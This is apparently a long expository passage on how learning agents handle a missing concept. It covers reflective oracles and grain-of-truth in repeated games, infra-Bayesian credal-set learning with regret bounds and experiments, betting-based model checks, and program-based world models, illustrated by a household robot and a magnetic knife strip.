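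The reason is simplest for players who care only about the current round. If both predict well, at least one of them must be randomising. A rational player randomises only when two actions have exactly equal expected payoffs. If B expects A to show heads with probability 0.127, B will randomise only if its payoffs make both actions equally good at exactly that probability. Only finitely many histories are possible after any given number of rounds, so B can have made only finitely many predictions. If the payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability that they make B indifferent at any of those predictions is zero. The proof for patient players is much longer, but it also concludes that the players would have to be exactly indifferent, now over many rounds in a row.

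### An oracle that may toss a coin

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult, and it may give answers that no program could compute. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. A reflective oracle answers questions about whether a program T outputs 1 on input x with a probability greater than a given number p. T may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

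Without random answers, a program could refute the oracle by diagonalisation, the kind of argument Putnam used against computable learners. Suppose a program T asks whether T itself outputs 1 with a probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the answer is always yes, T always outputs 0, and if the answer is always no, T always outputs 1, so the oracle is wrong either way. If the answer is yes 60% of the time, T outputs 1 only 40% of the time, and the rules then require a definite no. The only consistent possibility is a fair coin, as in matching pennies and for the same reason. T then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, which is the one case where the oracle may answer at random.

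Some programs run forever without producing an output, so their probabilities of outputting 0 and 1 add up to less than one. The oracle may assign the missing probability to either output, as long as its answers are consistent. This gives every program a proper probability distribution. Another program can find that distribution to any accuracy by asking the oracle about p = 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on.

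We can fix one reflective oracle and define the class as all strategies that programs with access to it can carry out. The class includes all computable strategies. It is also countable, because we can list all the programs, so a prior can give positive probability to every member.

The argument that the class contains its own best responses starts from a player's beliefs, which are a mixture of all the strategies in the class. A program can compute that mixture to any accuracy by querying the oracle about each strategy. If the player also knows the game's rules and they are computable, the program can estimate each action's expected total payoff to any accuracy, because discounting makes the distant future negligible.

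Estimates can't detect a tie, though, since two values that agree to a thousand decimal places may still differ. The program therefore consults the oracle once more. Let V(a) and V(b) be the values of two actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The program constructs a second program that outputs 1 with probability

½ + ½ × (V(a) − V(b))

and asks whether this is greater than one half. It takes action a if the answer is yes and action b if the answer is no. If one action is better, the oracle has to point to it. If the two are equally good, the answer may be random, but then either action is a best response. With more than two actions, the program compares them in pairs. The whole procedure is a program with access to the oracle, so the strategy it carries out is in the class.

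Bayesian players randomise in matching pennies because the oracle's random answer decides their move when heads and tails have exactly equal value. Wyeth and colleagues show that Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the class because the class violates the third condition. It contains a randomising strategy that, in round t, does the opposite of what the oracle indicates for the t-th program on the list. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on that list, so it eventually takes an action that the randomising strategy would never take in that round.

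They answer Foster and Young that the class allows only countably many payoffs, so nobody can perturb the payoffs by arbitrary real numbers. This seems a fair assumption for software, which stores numbers to finite precision. They add that the way the oracle treats programs that never halt affects the players' mixtures enough to make two values exactly equal. Ties are therefore possible here, though a continuous distribution would rule them out, but they depend on the oracle.

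### Known games and unknown games

Leike and colleagues presented this construction as a solution to the full grain-of-truth problem. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the proofs for several agents. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the earlier paper did not fully solve the problem Kalai and Lehrer posed. The earlier paper concentrated on games whose rules the players don't know, and its players had to use something other than Bayesian best responses in those games. For games with known rules, it suggested that Kalai and Lehrer's conditions could be met, but it didn't prove this or explicitly construct the class of strategies. It also wrongly stated that the players must know that the others are Bayesian.

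The newer paper fills this gap for known repeated games in which everyone sees everyone's actions. It constructs a single strategy in the class that can serve as a player's belief about any opponent. This works because the strategy satisfies, for every strategy in the class, the inequality that a mixture satisfies for each of its hypotheses. If all players hold this belief about each other and choose best responses to it, then for every ε, their play eventually becomes and stays ε-close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, with probability one. The players don't need to experiment.

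In an unknown game, where players may not even know that other players exist, Bayesian players can fail to play optimally even if they have a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies. One player keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds but could win all of them by always showing heads. The second wins one third but could win all of them by showing the opposite of the first player's pattern. Neither changes, because each has a prior that assigns a high probability to never receiving any reward again if it deviates. Since neither deviates, neither sees evidence that this belief is wrong.

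Thompson sampling avoids this. The agent samples a hypothesis according to its current probabilities, follows the best strategy for that hypothesis for a while, then samples again. Sometimes it samples a hypothesis under which breaking the habit is harmless, so it breaks the habit and learns what happens. If all players use Thompson sampling over the class, then in any computable game, repeated or not, the probability that a given player is within ε of a best response tends to one.

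This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because it compares a player only with the best it could still do from its present position. An agent that has ruined its prospects by experimenting still counts as playing a best response if it has no better option left. In the matching-pennies example the fear of permanent loss was groundless, but a robot that used Thompson sampling might do lasting damage, for example by running the microwave with a spoon inside.

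### Agents that predict themselves

The players so far predict everything except their own actions. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that also predict their own actions. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that generates both the agent's actions and its observations, and the agent updates on both. To have a grain of truth, the hypothesis space must therefore contain a universe that includes the agent, which reasons with that same hypothesis space.

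They give two constructions that achieve this. The first extends reflective oracles. The second, the reflective universal inductor, uses an oracle that answers questions about one particular mixture of programs, such as whether the mixture gives the next bit a probability greater than p. The programs in the mixture can consult the same oracle. This construction is closer to Solomonoff's predictor, since it doesn't reassign the probability of programs that never halt. However, all agents that use it must share one prior. Each agent can also ask only a bounded number of questions per action, so it can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

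An agent that predicts itself can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, an agent might expect its opponent to make the same choice as itself with probability r. Its expected payoff is then 3r if it cooperates and 5 − 4r if it defects, so it cooperates if r is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. A player that treats the opponent's choice as independent of its own always defects. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, their agents converge to new kinds of equilibrium that allow for correlations between agents' choices. A grain of truth therefore makes predictions accurate, but whether play approaches a Nash equilibrium also depends on how agents use their predictions to choose actions.

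### How far the solution reaches

No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable, meaning a program can produce estimates that converge to the oracle's answers but, as with Solomonoff's predictions, with no known bound on the error. Their program goes through a list of all possible questions. At stage k it searches for consistent answers to the first k questions, running every program involved for at most k steps. If no such answers fit with the earlier ones, it revises those. Each answer changes only a finite number of times, but the program has no way to detect when an answer is final. The two robots would have to decide who gets the microwave using answers that might still change. The construction therefore isn't usable yet, even though, as Leike and colleagues say, it can be approximated arbitrarily closely.

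All the players must also consult the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can differ on ties and on programs that never halt. Wyeth and colleagues find a shared oracle hard to justify as a model of people, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Two robots with the same software could perhaps share an approximation to one oracle, but it is harder to see how a robot and its owner could.

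An agent with the oracle might still lack a concept of another agent, just as Solomonoff's predictor might lack a variable for magnetism. In the unknown games, a hypothesis is a program for everything the agent observes, and Wyeth and colleagues note that this program need not separate an opponent from the rest of the environment.

The class is fixed before play begins, and it is so broad that no player who reasons with the same oracle will ever do anything outside it. This removes the need for ontology extension when predicting other reasoners, but it doesn't help an agent with a smaller class decide what to add when an opponent surprises it. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* comes closer to that situation. Its players frequently test their hypotheses about each other against recent actions and adopt a new hypothesis when the old one fails. Their strategies are only approximately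 best responses, so Foster and Young's impossibility theorem, which assumes perfect rationality, doesn't apply to them. But the players still need a source of new hypotheses, and a player who adopts one may change its own behaviour, which can make its opponent's hypothesis fail.

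## Acting on incomplete descriptions of the world

The household robot may not need to understand magnetism to tidy the kitchen. It could make plans that work whatever happens near the magnetic knife strip, without trying to predict what will happen there. Such an agent uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. These hypotheses can be true even if the world contains things they don't describe, which makes this approach the main alternative to enlarging the hypothesis space.

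It is also a response to the grain-of-truth problem. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) point out in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that if the best strategies against a class lie outside that class, at least one of two players has to learn without a grain of truth.

### Sets of probabilities

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that an agent uses together as one belief, because it has no good reason to pick one of them. The set must be closed and convex, meaning that it contains all limits and mixtures of its members. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, explains that this requirement costs nothing, since adding the limits and mixtures doesn't change any action's worst case. The usual rule is to choose the action whose worst-case expected reward is highest:

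best action = argmaxₐ min_{P ∈ C} E_P[r(a, o)]

Here C is the credal set and r(a, o) is the reward for action a when the outcome is o.

Suppose an event has a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6. A bet pays 1 if the event happens, and a safe option pays 0.4. In the worst case the bet is worth 0.3, so an agent following the worst-case rule takes the safe option. A Bayesian has to choose a single probability, and one who chooses 0.45 takes the bet. Compared with the safe option, the bet gains 0.2 on average if the true probability is 0.6 and loses 0.1 on average if it is 0.3.

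The opposite bet, which pays 1 if the event doesn't happen, is worth 0.4 in the worst case. Holding both bets would guarantee a payment of 1, yet the rule values them separately at 0.3 and 0.4. Kosoy recalls that people behave similarly in Daniel Ellsberg's experiment. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. People usually value a bet that pays $100 on red the same as one that pays $100 on black, but they value either bet less when the ball comes from the second urn. No single probability explains this, because it would make the two bets on the second urn worth $100 in total.

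Randomising can also help an agent that uses the worst-case rule. If it tosses a fair coin to decide which of the two bets to take, its expected payoff is 0.5 whatever the event's probability, which is more than the 0.4 from the safe option. A Bayesian agent never needs to randomise, since some single action always does at least as well.

A credal set can protect an agent from someone who knows more than it does. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes Bob, a Bayesian who faces two yes-or-no questions and thinks yes and no are equally likely for each. A skilled predictor picks one question, and Bob can bet on its answer, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. Bob assumes that the predictor's choice has nothing to do with whether he is right, so he expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But the predictor picks a question Bob will get wrong whenever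 there is one. Bob wins only if he would get both questions right, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents per bet. An agent whose credal set includes every way the choice of question could depend on the answers would decline, because it judges each bet by its worst expected result across the set, which here is a loss.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel built a theory of learning, called infra-Bayesianism, on these ideas. According to the podcast AXRP (2021), it is meant for cases where the true environment may be one the agent cannot consider, and for cases where the environment may be able to simulate what the agent will do. Kosoy says in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that the theory borrows from imprecise probability, previously used mostly by economists and decision theorists.

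An infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives each action a set of distributions over outcomes, called a credal set, whereas a Bayesian hypothesis gives it a single distribution. For example, the robot's hypothesis might be that an object it puts down more than 20 centimetres from the knife strip stays there with probability 0.999, and that anything may happen to an object it puts down closer. The actual distribution may be any in the set, and it may change each time and depend on what the agent did before. The hypothesis is true as long as the actual distribution is always in the set, so several hypotheses can be true at once. If the robot's hypothesis is true, so is a vaguer one that replaces 20 centimetres with a metre.

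An agent can still give each hypothesis a prior weight. It then uses these weights to average the hypotheses' worst-case values, so it assumes the worst only about what each hypothesis leaves open. A full description of the world takes more computation than the agent has. Partial hypotheses also avoid this problem, because the part they leave open can be arbitrarily complex.

### Updating

One obvious way to update a credal set is to condition each distribution in it separately. This can make an agent abandon a good plan for no good reason. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins £1. If it isn't, the agent learns this and then bets on red or black to win £1.

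Before the draw, a plan to bet on black wins with probability 2/3, since it wins if the ball is black or yellow. A plan to bet on red may win with a probability of only 1/3, because there may be no yellow balls. The agent therefore plans to bet on black. It then learns that the ball isn't yellow and conditions each distribution on this. The probability of red is now at least 1/3, but the probability of black may be zero, because all 60 of the balls that aren't red may be yellow. The agent switches to red, although its plan already allowed for the ball not being yellow.

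The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this by keeping track of what the agent would have won in the cases that didn't occur. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, represent each member of the set as a distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b. It values a reward function f at

λ × E_μ[f] + b

After an observation, the agent removes the excluded outcomes from the distribution without dividing by the remaining probability, and adds their expected reward to the offset b. If a fraction y of the balls is yellow, b becomes y. Betting on red is then worth 1/3 + y, which may be as low as 1/3. Betting on black is always worth (2/3 − y) + y = 2/3, so the agent keeps to its plan. In general, the agent also rescales the whole set so that a guaranteed reward of 1 is still worth 1. When there is only one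 distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

This consistency is a drawback when extending an ontology safely. The new offset depends on the rewards in cases that never happened, so the agent's updated belief depends partly on its goal. This makes it harder to change the world model without also changing the goal.

### Learning when nature can choose

Kosoy studies learning in bandits, the simplest kind of repeated decision. In each round the agent chooses an action, called an arm, sees an outcome and receives a reward, and nothing carries over to the next round except what the agent has learned. In an imprecise bandit, each arm has a fixed credal set, which the agent doesn't know. The regret after N rounds is

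N × V − (the lowest expected total reward that nature can impose)

where V is the best worst-case reward available to an agent that knows the true credal sets. The learner therefore competes with an agent that knows the true hypothesis but can't predict nature's choices. A common alternative compares the learner with the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, reject that standard because in some problems with several steps per round, the regret it measures must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

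In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets its traffic lights every day. The residents of one neighbourhood make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but whether they drive to the beach or the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. The learner has to find out the total number of trips, but never tries to predict how many go to each place.

Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that the evidence hasn't ruled out. It finds the one with the highest worst-case reward and repeats that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome allows it to rule out many more. The algorithm is therefore pessimistic about what a hypothesis leaves open but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. Up to logarithmic factors, and a term that hardly grows with N, its expected regret is at most proportional to

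(R/S) × D² × W^(5/6) × √N

D is the dimension of the hypothesis space, and W is the number of linear conditions that a hypothesis puts on the average outcome. R measures the size of the coefficients in those conditions. S is at most 1, and it is small when a credal set barely touches the edge of the set of possible outcomes. Since the total shortfall grows with √N, the average shortfall per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples.

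Regret grows only with the logarithm of N if misleading hypotheses are easy to expose. This means that whenever a false hypothesis would lead the learner to a bad arm, its predictions for that arm must differ from the truth by at least a fixed amount.

These bounds require each credal set to come from equations, such as "the average number of trips is 0.6", not inequalities. Kosoy gives a family of problems whose hypotheses are in effect inequalities, and proves that regret on them can grow like N^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is now the dimension of the space of arms. With 21 dimensions that is N^0.9, so the learner improves very slowly. This is a limitation because partial knowledge is often an inequality, such as "cups stay put at least 99% of the time". It matters less for an agent with few actions. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that such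 an agent can learn any class of imprecise bandits by mostly choosing the action with the lowest average loss so far and trying the others less and less often.

Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to rounds that consist of many steps. They reduced the dependence on the dimension from D² to D for one class of bandits. For reinforcement learning with finitely many states, they reduced the growth of regret from T^(2/3) to √T, where T is the number of episodes. But their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

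### Which problems a computer can solve

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which a learner can achieve √T regret over T rounds in polynomial time. Arms and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that connect the arm to the average outcome. The learner uses an ellipsoid to represent the combinations of arm and outcome that it considers possible. It repeats the arm with the best worst-case reward in the ellipsoid for a block of rounds, then enlarges the ellipsoid if the average outcome falls outside it. Blocks of fixed length give a regret of about T^(2/3). OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found that ending a block as soon as the outcomes stray far enough improves this to √T. No learner can do better than √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

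Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. One change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. A simplex is the natural choice for a robot whose outcomes are things like "on the counter" and "in the drawer". Another change is to let the arms form a polytope with many faces. In these cases, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis can't efficiently find the action with the best worst case. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning is easy but learning is still hard. If there are only a few arms, existing algorithms for adversarial bandits are efficient, so a robot choosing among ten ways to put down a spoon could use them.

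### The experiments of May 2026

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for problems where no state carries over between rounds. They first gave it a single distribution in four ordinary two-armed bandits, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

In their next task, the first arm paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities could change arbitrarily within these limits at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain that the two probabilities were at particular ends of their ranges. Some of these agents chose the first arm and risked averaging only 0.3. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would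 also choose the second arm. The task therefore shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on its prior, and the stated limits don't determine that prior.

They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and another containing $1. A predictor puts $10 in the closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone. Taking only the closed box pays more on average if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. The agent chose correctly at every level of accuracy, but it already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

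In the most informative task, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents had to find out which was which. In a risky world, the better arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent assumed the worst case. Some of the Bayesian agents were greedy, always choosing the arm with the highest expected reward, and others used Thompson sampling.

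| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Prior chance of a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
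| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesians with a very wrong prior, no better than a greedy Bayesian with the right one, and much worse than both kinds of Bayesian when the world was probably safe. Judging from the figures, each run had 100 pulls and the trap caused a loss of 1,000 on about one pull in a hundred. Always choosing the worse arm in a safe world would give a regret of 40, so the infra-Bayesian agent chose it almost every time.

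The experiment provides less evidence about missing hypotheses than the paper's title suggests. The Bayesian agents gave the risky world a probability of 1%, so their hypothesis space included it. Ignoring the trap, the better arm's expected reward is 0.4 per pull higher than the other arm's, and a 1% chance of the risky world reduces that lead by only about 0.1. A Bayesian agent that put the chance above about 4% would have been cautious too. The experiment therefore tests a badly chosen prior, while the case that matters most here is a hypothesis space that contains no risky world.

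### Are the guarantees strong enough?

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that the guarantees infra-Bayesianism can currently prove are rather weak, though stronger than those of classical learning theory. The essay considers an agent that makes a serious mistake whenever its observations follow one particular pattern. If every hypothesis makes the pattern extremely unlikely, the agent can have low regret under all of them despite this flaw. But the real environment may produce exactly that pattern, which could be, for example, a 1 in every round whose number is square-free (not divisible by any square greater than 1) and a 0 in all others.

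A partial hypothesis can rule out the flaw without describing the whole pattern. Suppose that observing a 1 is bad for the agent, and that one hypothesis requires a 0 in every round divisible by 4 or 9 but leaves the other rounds open. Nature could then show a 1 in two thirds of rounds. If it followed the square-free pattern instead, it would show a 1 in about 61% of rounds, which is only slightly fewer, and an agent with the flaw would make a mistake in every round. An agent with low regret under this hypothesis therefore can't have the flaw.

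The protection may fail when the agent gets more reward than its hypotheses guarantee. In the essay's example, an agent has learned that a hot stove burns its hand, and its hypotheses don't constrain the rest of the world. Then the weather improves and it finds a coin. The regret bound only limits how far the total reward can fall below the worst-case value. If the good luck adds more reward than the burns take away, the agent can touch the stove and still satisfy the bound.

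Kosoy replied that a natural algorithm would touch the stove only if doing so might be beneficial under some plausible hypothesis. Kosoy also proposed a stricter standard, under which the agent must converge to a plan that stays optimal under a little noise, but then withdrew it because two hypotheses can be true at once without sharing an optimal plan. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, since it can never rule out every way this might help. That may be acceptable in a theory of learning, but the owner of a household robot would want a firmer guarantee.

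The results with the safe world suggest that worst-case choice may be too cautious. Appel and Kosoy reply that a learner with low regret under every hypothesis also takes advantage of a favorable environment. When several hypotheses are true, its average reward approaches or exceeds the highest of their worst-case values. If the robot considers both "anything may happen to a spoon near the strip" and "a spoon near the strip stays put 90% of the time", and both are true, it will eventually do at least as well as the second guarantees. Excessive caution therefore suggests that the hypothesis space lacks narrow enough hypotheses. But a learner can discover that a narrow hypothesis is true only by trying actions that might turn out badly, and the theorems assume there are no traps.

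The hypotheses may also need more detail than any agent could hold. To prevent the problem with the stove, they would have to account for most of the good things that happen, including those unrelated to stoves. The essay considers adding a clause that everything else causes at most a certain loss on average, but finds no workable period for the average. A long enough run of bad luck would refute the clause over any fixed period, and if the period is the agent's whole life, the agent may have to spend much of that life testing it.

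Kosoy thinks it natural to assume that a rich but tractable prior exists. One reason is that a version of Solomonoff's prior with limited computation almost works, and fails only because some problems are hard to compute. Another is that deep learning uses simple algorithms and succeeds in many fields. Kosoy adds that an agent could represent hypotheses symbolically and reason about them without computing each one in full, as people seem to do. But nobody has yet produced such a prior. Kosoy and Pathak's later hardness results show that even small classes of partial hypotheses quickly become intractable.

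### What this does for an agent without the concept

A robot with only complete hypotheses would attribute jumping spoons to its gripper, as Berk's theorem predicts. The partial hypothesis about the knife strip already allows for jumping spoons, so they don't count against it. A robot with this hypothesis can keep making good predictions about cups in the rest of the kitchen, and it will avoid plans that depend on a spoon staying near the strip.

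But the robot has to describe what it doesn't know in its old terms. It has no predicate for what spoons and steel pans have in common, so it leaves open what happens to everything near the strip, including china cups, which would have stayed where it put them. With a concept of magnetism, it could tell which objects the strip would attract, and it could use the strip to hang the knives. No credal set can supply that concept, because its members are distributions over outcomes the agent can already describe.

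A vague hypothesis can also hide the need for a new concept. If it allows anything to happen near the strip, no observation there will contradict it, however regular the jumps are. The algorithms prefer a narrower hypothesis when it guarantees more reward, but they choose only among the hypotheses they were given. For the robot to learn about magnets, something else has to detect the pattern in the jumps and propose a variable that explains it.

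## Noticing a missing concept and proposing a new one

The household robot's posterior can't reveal that magnetism is missing from its model, because it only compares the hypotheses the robot already has. Suppose the robot has two hypotheses with equal priors, and one gave the observations a probability of 0.02 while the other gave them 0.01. The posterior odds are 2 to 1, and they would still be 2 to 1 if both probabilities were a million times smaller. The average probability that the hypotheses gave the observations, P(o), reflects how well the whole hypothesis space predicted them, but Bayes' rule divides by P(o), which removes this information from the posterior.

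A low P(o) alone wouldn't be much evidence of a missing concept either, because every long sequence is improbable. A fair coin gives each sequence of 100 tosses a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, however ordinary it looks. To test the whole space, we need to compare its predictions with data that the model itself generates or with the predictions of a rival.

### Predictive checks

A posterior predictive check compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. For example, suppose a coin comes up heads, tails, heads, tails and so on for 20 tosses, and the learner's model allows any bias but assumes the tosses are independent. Starting from a uniform prior over the bias, the learner concludes that the coin is probably close to fair. Checking the number of heads doesn't reveal a problem with the model, since ten out of 20 is typical of a fair coin. The problem shows up in the number of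 switches between heads and tails. The real data have 19, the maximum possible, but if the learner repeatedly draws a bias from its posterior and simulates 20 tosses, it will get 19 switches only about 1.4 times in a million.

This check works only because someone thought to count switches. It is also hard to use continuously, because a robot that repeats it after every observation with the same threshold will eventually raise a false alarm.

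### Betting against the model

Betting tests avoid the second problem. A bettor starts with £1 and bets on each observation before it arrives, at odds that are fair according to the model. If the bettor gave the actual outcome a probability of q and the model gave it p, the bettor's money is multiplied by q/p. If the model is true, no strategy gains or loses on average, and statisticians call the bettor's money a test martingale. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, if the model is true, the money has at most a 1 in 100 chance of reaching £100, however long the betting goes on. The amount at any moment is an e-value, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true.

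Suppose the bettor suspects that the coin alternates, and gives each switch a probability of 90%. At fair-coin odds, every switch multiplies the bettor's money by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and every repeat multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The bettor stakes nothing on the first toss. After nine alternating tosses, the bettor has £1.8⁸, or about £110.

So far this counts only against the fair coin, and the learner also has hypotheses with other biases. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) notes that no single test martingale works against every hypothesis in which the order of the observations carries no information, if the bettor sees them one at a time. One solution is to play a separate game against each bias and count only the smallest amount of money. If the coin really has one of these biases, the game against that bias is fair, and the smallest amount can't be larger than the amount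 in that game. Ville's bound therefore still holds. After nine tosses with five heads, the bias that is hardest to beat is 5/9, and the money in that game is

½ × 0.9⁸ / ((5/9)⁵ × (4/9)⁴) ≈ £104

Nine tosses are therefore enough to reject every independent-toss hypothesis at the 1% level. After 20 tosses the smallest amount is about £71,000.

Another solution is to bet on the order of heads and tails within each pair of tosses, as in *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (Saha and Ramdas, 2023). If the tosses are independent, heads-tails and tails-heads are equally likely whatever the bias, so one game is enough. The same bettor now gains a factor of 1.8 per pair and needs 18 tosses to pass £100. In Saha and Ramdas's simulations with binary data, the method that takes the smallest amount did better, but pairwise betting also works for continuous measurements.

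A bettor can find only the patterns it bets on. One that bet on repeats would lose 80% of its money at every switch. If the bettor splits the £1 equally among a thousand strategies, it ends up with at least a thousandth of what it would have made by putting everything on the best one. On the alternating coin, about twelve more tosses make up the difference. But the bettor will still miss any pattern that none of its strategies covers.

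The bettor doesn't need the missing concept, though. In the robot's kitchen, the bettor could bet that half of the objects put down near the knife strip will move. Under the loose-gripper hypothesis, each has a 1% chance of moving, so every object that moves multiplies the money by 50, and every object that stays put roughly halves it. If two objects out of four move, £1 becomes about £640. The bet uses only distance and movement, which the robot can already describe. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, the mixture had in effect won such a bet against the best single model, but Bayesian updating didn't adjust for it.

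### Noise, a wrong parameter or a missing variable

An agent can't tell from an alarm what to change. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) gives an example from a computer game in which a character tries to move right ten times. It moves six times and stays where it is the other four.

Suppose a model predicts that a character's action will succeed 90% of the time, but it succeeds in only six of ten trials. The fault may be a wrong parameter, which can be corrected by changing the prediction to 60%. If the outcomes are pure noise, no prediction can do better than that. If the model is missing a variable, predictions that use the variable will be more accurate. In this example, the missing variable is whether there is a wall to the character's right. All six successes had an open square there, and all four failures had a wall. The agent should therefore refit its parameters first,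 then group the cases by other features it has recorded and test whether the groups predict new cases better.

New cases are essential because a search through many features will find coincidences. A feature assigned by coin toss has a 1 in 512 chance of separating these ten cases perfectly. An agent that tries 500 such features has a 62% chance of finding at least one that does.

Sorting also fails if the missing variable has left no trace in the agent's records. Suppose the strip is an electromagnet whose current the robot can't observe. If the current stays on for hours at a time, the jumps will cluster, and the recent past will help predict the next one. If it switches on and off at random every second, the jumps will look like noise. A variable that has never changed produces no prediction errors, so a robot that has only worked in a kitchen without magnets has no reason to suspect that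 its model is missing one.

Several faults can also produce the same mixed outcomes. Courtis and colleagues note that a model may have put two kinds of object under one type, lost track of which object is which, or missed a hidden state that depends on earlier events. A robot that treats steel and wooden spoons as one type could split the type or add a property, and the jumps alone aren't evidence for one repair over the other.

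### Adding categories of a kind already foreseen

Nonparametric Bayesian models let the number of categories grow with the data. The best-known example is the Chinese restaurant process. If the robot has sorted n objects into categories, the next object belongs to a category that already has nₖ members with probability nₖ/(n + α), and to a new category with probability α/(n + α). A larger α makes new categories more likely.

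Suppose the robot has seen four cups, two plates and a knife, and α is 1. The next object is a cup with probability 4/8, a plate with probability 2/8, a knife with probability 1/8 and something new with probability 1/8. The robot then looks at the object, which is a colander. If each old category gives its appearance a probability of 0.001, and a new category gives it 0.05 on average, the probability that the object belongs to a new category rises to

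(0.125 × 0.05) / (0.125 × 0.05 + 0.875 × 0.001) ≈ 88%

With α = 1, the robot should expect about seven or eight categories after a thousand objects.

This frees the robot from a fixed list but doesn't extend its ontology, because the hypothesis space included every possible number of categories from the start. The designer also chose what a category consists of, such as a typical shape, size and colour. The robot can discover colanders this way, but not the category of objects that a strip attracts from a distance. If the designer added an unlimited supply of hidden properties that can affect how objects move, the robot might infer one that behaves like magnetism. But the designer would then have already foreseen that unknown properties can move things.

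### World models written as programs

A world model can also be a computer program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. A language model can then add magnetism by writing a few lines of code. This enlarges the set of programs to which the agent gives any weight, although the programming language could already express magnetism. Unlike Solomonoff's predictor, which gives weight to all programs, a language model proposes only a few, usually with names that people can read.

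Many of these systems still start with a fixed description of the state. In *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes many small programs, each predicting one attribute of one type of object, and the system then adjusts the programs' weights to fit the data. The language model can invent rules, but the attributes are supplied in its input, which lists each object's category, position and velocity.

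OPINE-World has to work out the objects and their properties as well. Courtis and colleagues tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The agent is given a grid of coloured pixels and the available actions, but not what the actions do or what the goal is. Later levels can introduce new objects and rules. In one of the simpler games, clicking a square changes its colour, and the player has to match a pattern encoded in the neighbouring squares.

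The system keeps notes in plain language, including unconfirmed guesses. It also keeps a table of how often each effect has occurred and a Python program that predicts the next state and reward. When a prediction fails, the system abandons its plan and may collect a few more observations. A language model then rewrites the program until it reproduces everything in the record.

### How OPINE-World finds what is missing

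The table groups observations by the type of object, the action and the context, such as which objects are next to it. For each group, the system estimates the probability of each effect and calculates

η = H(q) / log m, where q(e) = (1 + count of e) / (m + n)

Here n is the number of observations in the group, m is the number of possible effects, and H is entropy, which is zero if one effect is certain and largest if all are equally likely. The system logs the weighted average of η over all groups as "ontology error". Courtis and colleagues now prefer the term "aggregate uncertainty", because the average also rises when the system has few observations or has misidentified an object.

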